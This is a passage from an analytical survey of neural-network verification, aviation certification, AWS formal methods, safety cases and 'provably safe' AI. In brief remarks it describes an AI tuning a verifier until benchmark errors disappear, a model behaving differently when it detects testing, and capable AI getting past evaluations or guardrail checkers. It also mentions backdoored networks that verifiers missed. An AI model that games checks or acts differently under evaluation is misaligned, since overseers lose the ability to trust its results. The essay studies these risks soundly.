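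The first checker for Marabou's proofs was written in C++ and could have had bugs too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote another in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and proved the new checker correct. They hope this will also let people use network verifiers inside proof assistants, which already call other automatic solvers in a similar way.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, develops proofs for verifiers that use branch and bound. Each proof is a tree of cases, and a checker confirms that the property holds at the end of every branch. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT, which made 94 errors in the 2026 competition. The organisers did not ask for proofs, but if they had, a checker could have rejected any that were false. Ladner and colleagues list such proof checking as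 a long-term goal for the competition.

Daggitt (2026) explains why a more ambitious approach, putting the whole network into a proof assistant and doing everything there, does not work in practice. Even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters, and just writing one down may crash the proof assistant. PyTorch also has more than 3,500 types of operation, each of which might need its own definition.

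A simpler verification method is easier to prove correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025), Tobler, Syeda and Murray proved the correctness of a program that uses an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change. If the top label's score is far enough ahead of the others, no small change to the input can change the answer, and the program certifies the answer as robust. They found that earlier programs of this type could certify answers that were not robust, partly because their method of estimating the limit can give too low a value. The proof rules out this mistake, but because such limits are loose, the program will fail to certify many robust answers.

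None of these proofs automatically closes the implementation gap. Marabou's proofs are about a network that calculates with real numbers, so even a perfect checker would accept a proof that the real-number version of a backdoored network is safe. Users need both a checked proof and a reason to believe that it covers rounding on their computer.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck makes these questions more pressing because AI wrote most of it. Its name comes from "vibe coding", which means telling an AI what a program should do and letting it write the code, often without reading the result closely. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, mostly used Claude Opus 4.8. They combined several known methods with a way of splitting problems on graphics processors that they think may be new. Vibecheck came second in the competition and had no errors.

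This record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the 1,947 properties Vibecheck proved might suggest. In most cases, nobody knew the right answer in advance, so a false proof would have counted as correct unless another tool found a counterexample. The properties with hidden counterexamples are a better test. Vibecheck reported no false proofs on the 45 where α,β-CROWN found a counterexample. By the 3/p rule, even 45 independent trials would show only that Vibecheck reports false proofs for fewer than about 7% of such properties. These trials were not independent, because they involved just two networks. In some of them, an ordinary attack may have found the counterexample, so Vibecheck may never have tried to construct a proof.

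The benchmarks were also public while developers prepared their tools. A developer, or an AI working for one, can keep changing a verifier until it makes no visible errors on those benchmarks. Heavy penalties encourage developers to remove the bugs that the competition can detect, but do nothing about the others.

α,β-CROWN has some advantages here. It builds on years of published work, and other researchers have used its code and looked for mistakes in it. This is the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues thought essential. Yet nobody has proved that α,β-CROWN is correct either, and all three configurations of its earlier version, β-CROWN, missed three of the four backdoors that Szász and colleagues tried on them.

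The best reason to trust Vibecheck would be a proof with each answer, in a form that a small checker can read. Wehbe and Bak could then let an AI rewrite any part of the search. A bug might make Vibecheck slower or stop it from finding a proof, but a correct checker would reject any false proof. People would still need to examine the checker and the statement of the property, but both are much shorter than the verifier. Until then, a developer who wants to rely on one of Vibecheck's proofs should at least confirm it with a verifier that shares little of its code, and test the network on the computer that will run it.

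## Do the properties that can be proved match what people need from a network?

A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. Nobody can specify which grids of pixels show a pedestrian, whereas the developers of seL4 could specify every system call. Bollig (2026) discusses the same problem for pictures of cats and dogs in *Verification of Neural Networks*, and notes that we probably wouldn't need the network if we could write such a specification.

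Definitions in words don't help much. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". Read literally, this excludes someone in a wheelchair, and the white paper suggests that "person" may be closer to what the engineers meant. But a person is no easier to define in pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a definition that mentions legs, arms, a torso and a head, but those four terms are undefined too.

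The white paper concludes that the training data must count as part of the specification. An engineer can then measure how often the network agrees with the labels, but the labels do not give the right answer for any picture outside the data. Researchers usually extend the labels to nearby pictures by requiring local robustness around each example. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this approach "extremely overfitted" because it treats the examples as the whole concept.

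### What researchers prove instead

A network can be locally robust and still give wrong answers. Monotonicity is closer to what people might demand. For example, a bank could require that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the applicant's credit score. A network that gave everyone the same score would meet this requirement, so monotonicity is also far from a full specification. An output range limits the answers themselves, for example by setting a maximum steering angle.

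Two other properties concern a physical system controlled by a network. Stability means that the system returns to its target and stays near it, as when an aircraft drifts off the centre of a runway and steers back. Collision avoidance means that two vehicles never come closer than a stated distance. These properties are much closer to what people need, but proving them requires a model of how the vehicles move.

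Most research has concentrated on local robustness. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for writing and checking specifications, notes that the verification competition's original format for properties was designed for robustness. That format could describe only one network at a time and could not directly express monotonicity, which requires comparing two runs of the same network. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics could also fill a couple of thousand lines in the format. Ladner and colleagues explain that the format introduced in 2026 can describe several networks and nonlinear conditions. Developers can therefore state more of the properties they want, even if verifiers cannot yet prove them.

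### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is the best-studied case in which engineers wrote down requirements for a network. An early version used a table of more than 2 gigabytes that listed the best advice for each situation. Engineers doubted that certified aircraft computers had enough memory for it, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. That network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five options, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. The options are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

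*Reluplex* (2017) reports attempts to prove ten properties of these networks with the solver of that name.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
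| 3 and 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| 6, 9 and 10 | The advice is consistent in a particular region | 1 each | All proved |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
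| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault in the network, whose advice contradicted the table. Simulations had also shown this, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but engineers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The failures were not rare. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), which describes a way to count violations instead of stopping at the first, gives a provable lower bound of 2.35% on how often one of the networks violates the property. If the engineers were right to accept this, the requirement was wrong, not the networks.

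None of the ten properties requires the aircraft to stay apart, and *Reluplex* left that question for future work. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories. For example, properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. A system could obey them by advising a strong left turn one second and a strong right turn the next, and the aircraft would fly more or less straight into the intruder.

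### The networks in flight

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the complete system avoids collisions. They simplified the task by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They divided all near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether their advice would have led from there to the near-collision. They repeated this step until either no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, which is outside the system's range. The second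 outcome means that an encounter can begin at a safe distance and end in a near-collision. They had rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, so they replayed each such encounter on the original system without rounding.

This usually produced a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, an intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path. The system advised a turn back into the intruder's path, causing a near-collision that would not otherwise have happened.

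In another case, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. The intruder was then passing directly behind the aircraft, where the number for its angle jumps from −180 degrees to 180. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* uses the term "embedding gap" for mismatches between things in the world and the numbers that represent them. A proof of local robustness could easily miss this mismatch, because the two angles, though almost the same in the sky, are as far apart as possible in the network's input.

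Random testing rarely finds these cases. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number the system's developers used. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch averaged about 17 near-collisions. When the altitude difference was changing, only about seven occurred in 150 million encounters, and all of them involved a much slower aircraft than in the worst cases found by working backwards.

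Bak and Tran did prove a narrower result, that the version with rounded inputs is safe under their assumptions if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. If a developer chose to fly with the rounded version, the proof would apply to the system in use.

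These networks were an early prototype, and no system can prevent every collision with a faster intruder that is trying to hit the aircraft. Engineers therefore usually judge such systems by how much they reduce near-collisions overall, and by that measure ACAS Xu could still be worth having. But Bak and Tran's intruders flew in a straight line, and someone who had read only the list of proved properties would have had no warning that the system could steer the aircraft into such an intruder.

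### Small changes to pixels

For image classifiers, researchers use a small distance between pixel values as a substitute for "looks the same". In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this substitute on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They altered pictures within this limit to try to make people see a different digit. The network's labels matched people's on 60% of the pictures altered by a program and on only 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than guessing. Because the proof was correct, the network was guaranteed to keep labelling a picture as a 3 even after someone had turned it into a 5.

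Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and then added random noise of the same total size to the original photograph. The goldfinch was still easy to see through the noise. Because the two changes are the same size, any size limit that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. A smaller limit would exclude the pineapple, but it would also exclude many harmless changes.

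They also proved that a distance measure matching human judgement would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose we had a measure under which any two pictures of the same digit were closer together than two pictures of different digits. We could then label any new picture correctly by comparing it with one example of each digit and choosing the nearest. Such a measure would therefore already contain the concept that the network is supposed to learn. The same difficulty ruled out a specification of "pedestrian".

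This criticism is strongest for large distances. A change of 0.4 is more than 100 of the 256 levels of brightness, while the networks for colour photographs were certified for changes of at most eight levels. Changing every pixel by eight levels hardly ever makes one object look like another. But *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that the regions verifiers can certify around known examples are too small to include the pictures in the test set. An engineer can therefore infer almost nothing about a new photograph of a pedestrian from a proof about an earlier one.

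Developers also cannot require a classifier to be robust on every possible picture. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves that, for any classifier of n-by-n pictures and all but one of its labels, a change whose Euclidean length grows only with √n can alter the label of almost every picture that has it. The greatest possible distance between two pictures grows with n, so this change becomes relatively small as pictures get larger. However, the theorem covers every possible grid of pixels, and nearly all of these look like static, so it does not rule out robustness on the tiny share that look like photographs.

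Certificates can also mislead people who use them to judge individual answers. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that a network can give an altered picture both the wrong label and a valid certificate.

Geng and colleagues propose defining a class by what happens inside the network instead. For example, they record which units are usually on or off for pictures of a 7, then try to prove that every input with this pattern gets the label 7. Their patterns covered 84% of the data in a collection of handwritten digits, and far larger regions than the usual ones. But the definition of a 7 then comes from the network being examined. If the network has learned to rely on something irrelevant in its training pictures, the pattern probably includes it.

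### Requirements on the controller

A more promising approach is to specify physical quantities. *VERIFAI* (2019), a paper on a toolkit for analysing AI systems, says that formally specifying perception is "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The toolkit therefore uses easily stated requirements on the whole system, such as how far a car must stay from other road users.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn a requirement of this type into one that a verifier can check on the network alone. One of their examples is a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. Suppose the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, and braking can reduce that closing speed by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs two seconds to stop gaining on the one in front, and it gains 10 metres in that time. In general,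 if the closing speed is v and the braking rate is B, braking prevents a crash as long as the gap is larger than

v² / (2B).

Now suppose the controller makes one decision a second. If the car coasts until the next decision, the gap shrinks by 10 metres and the car needs more than 10 metres left for braking, so coasting is safe only if the gap is more than 20 metres. If the car accelerates by 2 metres per second every second, the gap shrinks by 11 metres and braking from the higher speed takes another 14.4, so the gap must be more than 25.4 metres. With a gap of 25 metres, the controller may therefore brake or coast, but not accelerate at that rate.

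A set of rules like this is called a control envelope. After any action the rules allow, the gap is still large enough for braking to work. This property is an invariant, like those in proofs about loops, and it means the car never crashes, however long the journey lasts. Engineers can prove this once, without mentioning a neural network. The verifier then only has to show that the network's choice obeys the rules for every gap and speed at which braking would still work. The network can learn everything else from data, such as how to keep passengers comfortable and save fuel.

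The rules contain squared terms, but most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool that splits the problem into linear pieces without losing any cases. They applied it to networks that tell aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. In some scenarios they proved safety for unlimited time, and in others they listed every region where the network could give unsafe advice. By contrast, methods that follow the network and the aircraft forward step by step typically cover only seconds of flight.

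The proof relies on equations of motion that assume the car in front keeps a constant speed, so it no longer applies if that car brakes suddenly. It also assumes that the controller receives the true gap and speed. If a network estimated these from a camera, we would again have to specify what the pixels show.

### Generated pictures

One way to include the camera is to model the pictures it produces. Katz, Corso and colleagues did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. The controller receives a 128-pixel picture, but just two numbers describe the aircraft's situation: its distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose.

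The group trained a second network, a generator, to produce a plausible runway picture from these two numbers and two others, which represent variations such as the position of the painted dashes. They fed its pictures into the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, so they could divide the possible positions into small cells and find the range of steering commands for each. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and get close to the centre within a few seconds.

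The proof covers every picture the generator can produce. The group trained the generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, showing a 200-metre stretch of one runway. They then measured how closely it could reproduce each of these pictures. This is a sensible check, but it compares the generator with the simulator, not with a real camera. If the generator cannot produce pictures of a wet runway or pictures taken through a dirty lens, the proof does not cover them. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), which builds on this method, still reports that no established method can model the range of real pictures a system might encounter.

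*CAMUS* (2019) proposes using a simulator to give "pedestrian" an exact meaning. The simulator's settings determine whether and where a pedestrian appears on the road, so anyone can check them to see whether a picture contains one. A developer could then try to prove that a car avoids every pedestrian the simulator can draw. Whether this protects real people depends on how well the simulator depicts them.

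### Monitors and fallbacks

A developer can also check each of the network's decisions at runtime instead of verifying the network itself. Teuber and colleagues build on ModelPlex, a method that turns a proved control envelope into a formula for a runtime monitor. If the network in the car outputs a command to accelerate when the gap is 25 metres, the monitor rejects the command and a simple fallback, full braking, takes over. The proof covers the monitor and the fallback, so the network can be any size and developers can retrain it as often as they like.

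A safe fallback protects the system only if it is available in every situation that the monitor allows. A car can brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. The fallback may also cause dangers that the model leaves out, such as a collision with the car behind. A network that constantly triggers the fallback would be safe but not very useful.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe a different fallback for simplified versions of the aircraft systems. The original table of advice is already a complete specification, so they run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a much smaller table. In flight, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. In their best designs, the network gets at least 97% of the entries right. The combined system for horizontal turns agrees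 with the full table on every entry and is almost a thousand times smaller.

An aircraft's position seldom matches a table entry exactly, so the guarantee applies in flight only if the system rounds its inputs to the table's grid. Earlier researchers used verifiers to check the regions between grid points as well, but for a narrower set of situations. Agreement with the table also doesn't show that the table's advice prevents collisions. Showing that requires an analysis like Bak and Tran's. Most tasks that people give to neural networks have no table of right answers.

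Monitors share the weakness of other physical specifications, because they depend on information about where things are. If a car's camera network misses a pedestrian, the monitor receives a description of an empty road and allows the car to accelerate.

### Are partial specifications worth proving?

Defenders of network verification can point out that seL4's developers also chose which properties to prove, and that chosen properties can support much wider conclusions. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, for example, integrity lets an engineer run a large unverified program beside a critical one and still prove that the first cannot interfere with the second, provided the proof's assumptions hold and the system is set up correctly. The car's control envelope similarly leaves out nearly everything about good driving but is enough to rule out one kind of crash. Checking even an isolated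 property can expose a fault, as happened with property 8.

Critics can reply that functional correctness covers everything a system call does, whereas a network can satisfy local robustness and still misclassify every image. They can add that users of an operating system rely on the properties proved for seL4. Neural network researchers have often proved robustness because it was the property they could state formally.

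*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* sets out three steps for connecting provable properties to what people need. The first is to prove a property of the network as a function on numbers, the second is to show what this implies about the things the numbers represent, and the third is to show that the whole program is then safe. Engineers can carry out all three for the car that follows another, given the equations of motion and accurate sensors. For a pedestrian detector, researchers can take the first step by proving robustness around a collection of photographs. They cannot take the second, because nobody has a precise description of the images the detector will receive. Partial specifications are therefore well worth proving for controllers, where an argument connects the property to the vehicle's safety. For perception, a robustness proof can rule out certain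 attacks, but it gives a passenger very little reason to believe that the car will detect someone crossing the road.

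## How do engineers and regulators combine proofs with tests?

Engineers who can prove some properties of a system still test it, so they must decide which claims each method should support. Civil aviation has had written rules on this since 2011.

### Software in aircraft

Makers of airliner software normally get it approved by following DO-178C, a standard published jointly by RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The standard has five levels, based on the harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). It lists objectives for developers to meet, 71 at level A and 26 at level D. It sets no failure rate for software, because testing could not demonstrate one as low as level A would need.

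Developers start with requirements for the whole system and break them down until each is detailed enough to code from. They must be able to trace all the code back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements, covering abnormal inputs as well as normal ones, and measure how much of the code the tests ran. If some code didn't run, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

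At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision go both ways. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and either the left or the right wheel is turning. An engineer first tests the aircraft on the ground with only the left wheel turning, which should allow reverse thrust. Changing either condition alone, by putting the aircraft in the air or stopping the left wheel, should block it. With the aircraft on the ground and the left wheel stopped, starting the right wheel should allow it again. That takes four tests instead of eight. A decision with 20 conditions would need about 21 tests instead of more than a million, but nearly all the combinations would remain untested.

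DO-333, a supplement from the same year, lets a proof replace some of these tests. For a function like `max`, an engineer can prove that the code meets its specification instead of testing it on chosen pairs, after justifying that the proof method is sound. Airbus has replaced tests of individual functions with proofs for some of the A380's software.

Engineers can't measure how much of the code their tests exercise if they don't run any, so the supplement requires other evidence that nothing was missed. The requirements must specify the output for every input, the code must not use or change data in ways the requirements don't mention, and every part of the code must be able to run. These rules deal with the gaps in the specifications of `max`, which allowed a wrong answer or stray changes to memory.

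Whatever they prove, developers must still run the finished program on the type of computer the aircraft uses, to check things such as timing, memory use and communication with the hardware. If the proof is about the source code, they must also show that the compiler preserved the property they proved.

Formal tools can also help with the remaining tests. Collins Aerospace (2019), an American avionics maker, was developing a tool to generate tests for flight-control software. The company estimated that an earlier formal tool had saved $1.5 million on one program.

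The developers of the seL4 kernel divide the work between proofs and tests in a similar way, although no standard requires it. The hundreds of tests they run on each change check the proof's assumptions, such as those about caches, and whether the specification matches what the developers intended. According to the seL4 project, the tests also cover configurations without a proof and check that libraries built on the kernel still work. Tests of the verified code can also reveal a programmer's mistake within minutes, before anyone has tried to repair the proof.

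### Amazon's cloud services

No regulator asks Amazon Web Services, a cloud-computing business, for proofs, so its engineers use them only where they expect a benefit. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) explains why testing was not enough. By 2013, the company's storage service, S3, was handling 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request happens about every 15 minutes.

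From 2011 the engineers wrote models of their designs in TLA+, a language created by Leslie Lamport, who had defended verification in the 1979 letters. A model lists the steps the system can take, including crashes and lost messages, and the properties it must keep, such as never losing data it has accepted for storage. A program called a model checker then follows every possible sequence of steps. If a sequence breaks a property, the checker reports it to the engineer as a counterexample. The checker can only search a small version of the system completely, so its result is not a proof for systems of every size.

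A good example is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its engineer had already tested it on a simulated network that lost, repeated and reordered messages, and had run long stress tests on real machines. He had also written informal proofs, which uncovered several bugs. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a model. The model checker found that a series of failures and recoveries could lose data, and the shortest such series had 35 steps. Even with two possible events at each step, there would be about 34 billion series of that length, which helps explain why the tests and reviews had missed this one.

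Another team had a known bug that had appeared only after months of testing, and the model checker found it in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a repair, but when an engineer added the repair to the model, the checker found another way for the same problem to occur.

These models describe designs, not code. When engineers asked how they could know that the code matched the design, Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know". Ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) described a partial solution. Many engineers had found TLA+ too mathematical, so AWS began to use P, a language closer to ordinary programming. In 2023, AWS built a tool that compares the logs of a running system with its P model and reports any behaviour the model does not allow. The tool can detect a mismatch only in logged runs, but these can include runs that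 serve real customers.

AWS uses the same idea in much of its testing. The hardest part of testing with random inputs is often knowing the right answer, and a formal specification can supply it. For Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what, the engineers proved security properties of one version, then checked that the faster version customers use gave the same answers on many inputs. When fuzzing a database that splits its data between machines, they compared its answers with those of a version that doesn't split the data, much as Csmith compares compilers.

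Fault injection means deliberately causing failures, such as stopping a server or delaying a disk, to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. Amazon ran 733 such experiments on its shopping site before its 2024 Prime Day sale. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, who traced 92% of the catastrophic failures they examined in distributed systems to mishandled errors that were not fatal in themselves. Error-handling code seldom runs in ordinary use, so its bugs can remain for a long time.

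AWS reserves full proofs for a few critical parts, such as the boundary between a customer's virtual machine and the computer it runs on. It has also used proofs to make code faster. Its engineers rewrote an encryption routine for one of Amazon's processors, making the routine up to 94% faster, and proved that the new version was still correct.

Both articles come from people who promote these methods inside Amazon, and neither compares similar projects with and without them. Brooker and Desai also don't say how many bugs fuzzing and fault injection found, so their article can't show which method gives the best return. The DynamoDB bug is still good evidence that a model can find what thorough testing misses. AWS's reliance on fault injection is evidence for the value of testing, since a model includes only the failures somebody thought to describe.

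### Rules for learned components

DO-178C's main safeguards against unintended behaviour do not work for neural networks. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk by an engineer at Collins Aerospace (Cofer, 2023), explains that tests can exercise all the code too easily. The program that runs a ReLU network can consist of a few short loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. Processing a single picture may run every line and take every branch, whatever the weights are. Nobody can trace a weight back to a requirement either.

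The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace studied whether formal methods could help assess learned systems, and published their report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can provide evidence for several of the agency's objectives, including that a network is robust and behaves as intended. The partners demonstrated this on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They used statistical methods alongside the proofs, for example to assess the quality of the data. They concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger networks.

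Cofer suggested starting with two kinds of network. If a failure would have only minor effects, developers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. If the network is simple, with a few sensor readings as inputs, they could use it even at level A, provided they justified the claim that it has no unintended behaviour by proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Networks that process camera images fit neither case when a mistake could be serious. He described perception as both a strength of neural networks and the hardest part to verify.

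The industry's standard is more cautious. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE International has been writing a guide to machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition would cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It would go no higher than level C, which excludes the simple level A networks that Cofer had in mind. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development.

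EASA's rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first formal proposal in November 2025, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) says that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

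In the meantime, developers can use EASA's concept paper, which is non-binding guidance. The second edition dates from March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems that may operate with no person present. Comments closed in August. None of this guidance requires proof. EASA told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the system.

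### A safety case for a bearing

When no standard lists the right tests, developers can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They start with one main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence or an assumption for each. Under University of York guidance on machine learning, for instance, developers can verify a learned model by testing or formal methods.

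Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, studied a network that estimates how long a part will last. They wanted to show that small changes in the input cannot change the estimate much, and that the estimate responds sensibly as signs of damage grow. They could not efficiently check this for all inputs at once, so they used a verifier to check it around each recording in a test set, and also searched for counterexamples. They left for later the question of how well these local results represent the general property.

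Here is a short safety case for a similar network, with invented numbers. The network uses vibration data to estimate how long an engine bearing will last, and an airline wants to replace the bearing when the estimate is 100 hours or less. The main claim is that fewer than one bearing in 100 will wear out before mechanics replace it.

The engineers take 300 bearings that were not used in training, run them until they fail, and compare the network's estimates of remaining life with the actual values. No estimate is more than 50 hours too high. In service, however, the vibration sensors may read up to 1% too high or too low. For every recording from the test, a verifier proves that an error of this size cannot raise the estimate by more than 10 hours. So with any sensor error up to 1%, the estimates for all 300 bearings would have been at most 60 hours too high.

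By the 3/p rule, 300 successes in 300 trials give 95% confidence that this limit holds for more than 99% of bearings like these. Because of the proof, each trial covers every reading the sensor could have given, not only those it gave. Recordings of the same bearing are not independent, so each bearing counts as one trial, however many recordings the engineers made of it.

The network makes a new estimate after every 20 hours of flying. If an estimate is above 100 hours, the bearing really has more than 40 left, so it will still have at least 20 left at the next estimate. When an estimate first falls to 100 or lower, the mechanics therefore have at least 20 flying hours to replace the bearing.

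| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| No estimate for the 300 bearings was more than 50 hours too high | Test |
| A sensor error of up to 1% raises none of these estimates by more than 10 hours | Proof |
| The combined limit of 60 hours holds for more than 99% of similar bearings | Test and proof, with 95% confidence |
| If the limit holds, mechanics have at least 20 flying hours to act | Proof |
| Bearings in the airline's engines wear like the 300 on the test rig | Assumption, supported by comparing loads and temperatures |
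| The sensors are never wrong by more than 1% | Assumption, supported by the maker's data |
| The verifier is sound, including for rounding on the airline's computer | Assumption, supported by a second verifier |
| The airline uses the same network, and mechanics act in time | Assumption, supported by inspections |

The main claim depends on every row of the table. If the sensors in old engines drift by 3%, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to those engines. Ladner and colleagues recorded enough verifier errors in the 2026 competition that the assumption of soundness should be checked. The case also shows which uses the evidence is too weak to support. One failure in 100 may be acceptable if a separate alarm detects a failing bearing, but not if the failure could bring down an aircraft.

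Critics of safety cases argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. Nancy Leveson, who had opposed Fetzer, made this argument in 2011. She warned of confirmation bias and wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be dangerous. In the bearing example, the engineers might choose a sensor error of 1% because the proof succeeds at 1% and fails at 3%.

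The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish." Its writers had started out believing the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left many of the hazards they listed unresolved.

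Defenders reply that this was a badly made safety case, and that Haddon-Cave himself recommended making safety cases shorter and easier to understand rather than abandoning them. They add that the assumptions would exist even if nobody wrote them down. A reviewer who sees the 1% figure in writing can ask for the sensor records. Some defenders also want the writers to record and answer every reason they can think of to doubt each claim, preferably with help from people who gain nothing if the system is approved.

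This reply is convincing about what a safety case can do, but a good safety case depends on a reviewer with the time, knowledge and authority to reject it. There is also little evidence on whether industries that use safety cases have fewer accidents than they would under a fixed list of rules. Regulators have less choice with learned systems, because nobody yet knows which rules should be on the list.

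### Audits of general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, have no counterpart to DO-178C. Confidence in them currently rests on evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and on audits of their developers.

An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. But such an audit cannot make the tests stronger, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently in use.

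## Could proofs provide assurance for general-purpose AI systems?

Some researchers think that evaluations will never be enough for very capable AI, and that developers should have to prove it safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the strongest version of this argument in *Provably safe systems*, claiming that the only way to guarantee control of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) is to build it so that it provably meets requirements set by people.

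Tegmark and Omohundro's plan does not require people to understand how the AI works. An AI's calculations are dangerous only if they lead to harmful actions, so people can set exact limits on its actions, called "guardrails". The AI must then prove that each action it recommends stays within them, and a checker blocks any action without a valid proof. A more intelligent AI may be better at getting past tests, but it cannot prove something false if the checker is sound. The plan does need a formal description of everything the actions might affect. They wrote that people can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems, and most of the later dispute is about that claim.

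Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader family of methods. The 17 researchers behind it included Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex. In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative guarantee that comes from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
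- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides the guarantee that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

For Dalrymple and colleagues, the guarantee can be a proof that the AI always meets the specification, a proved limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with enough computation. They also rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked.

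| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges go by their intuitions |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
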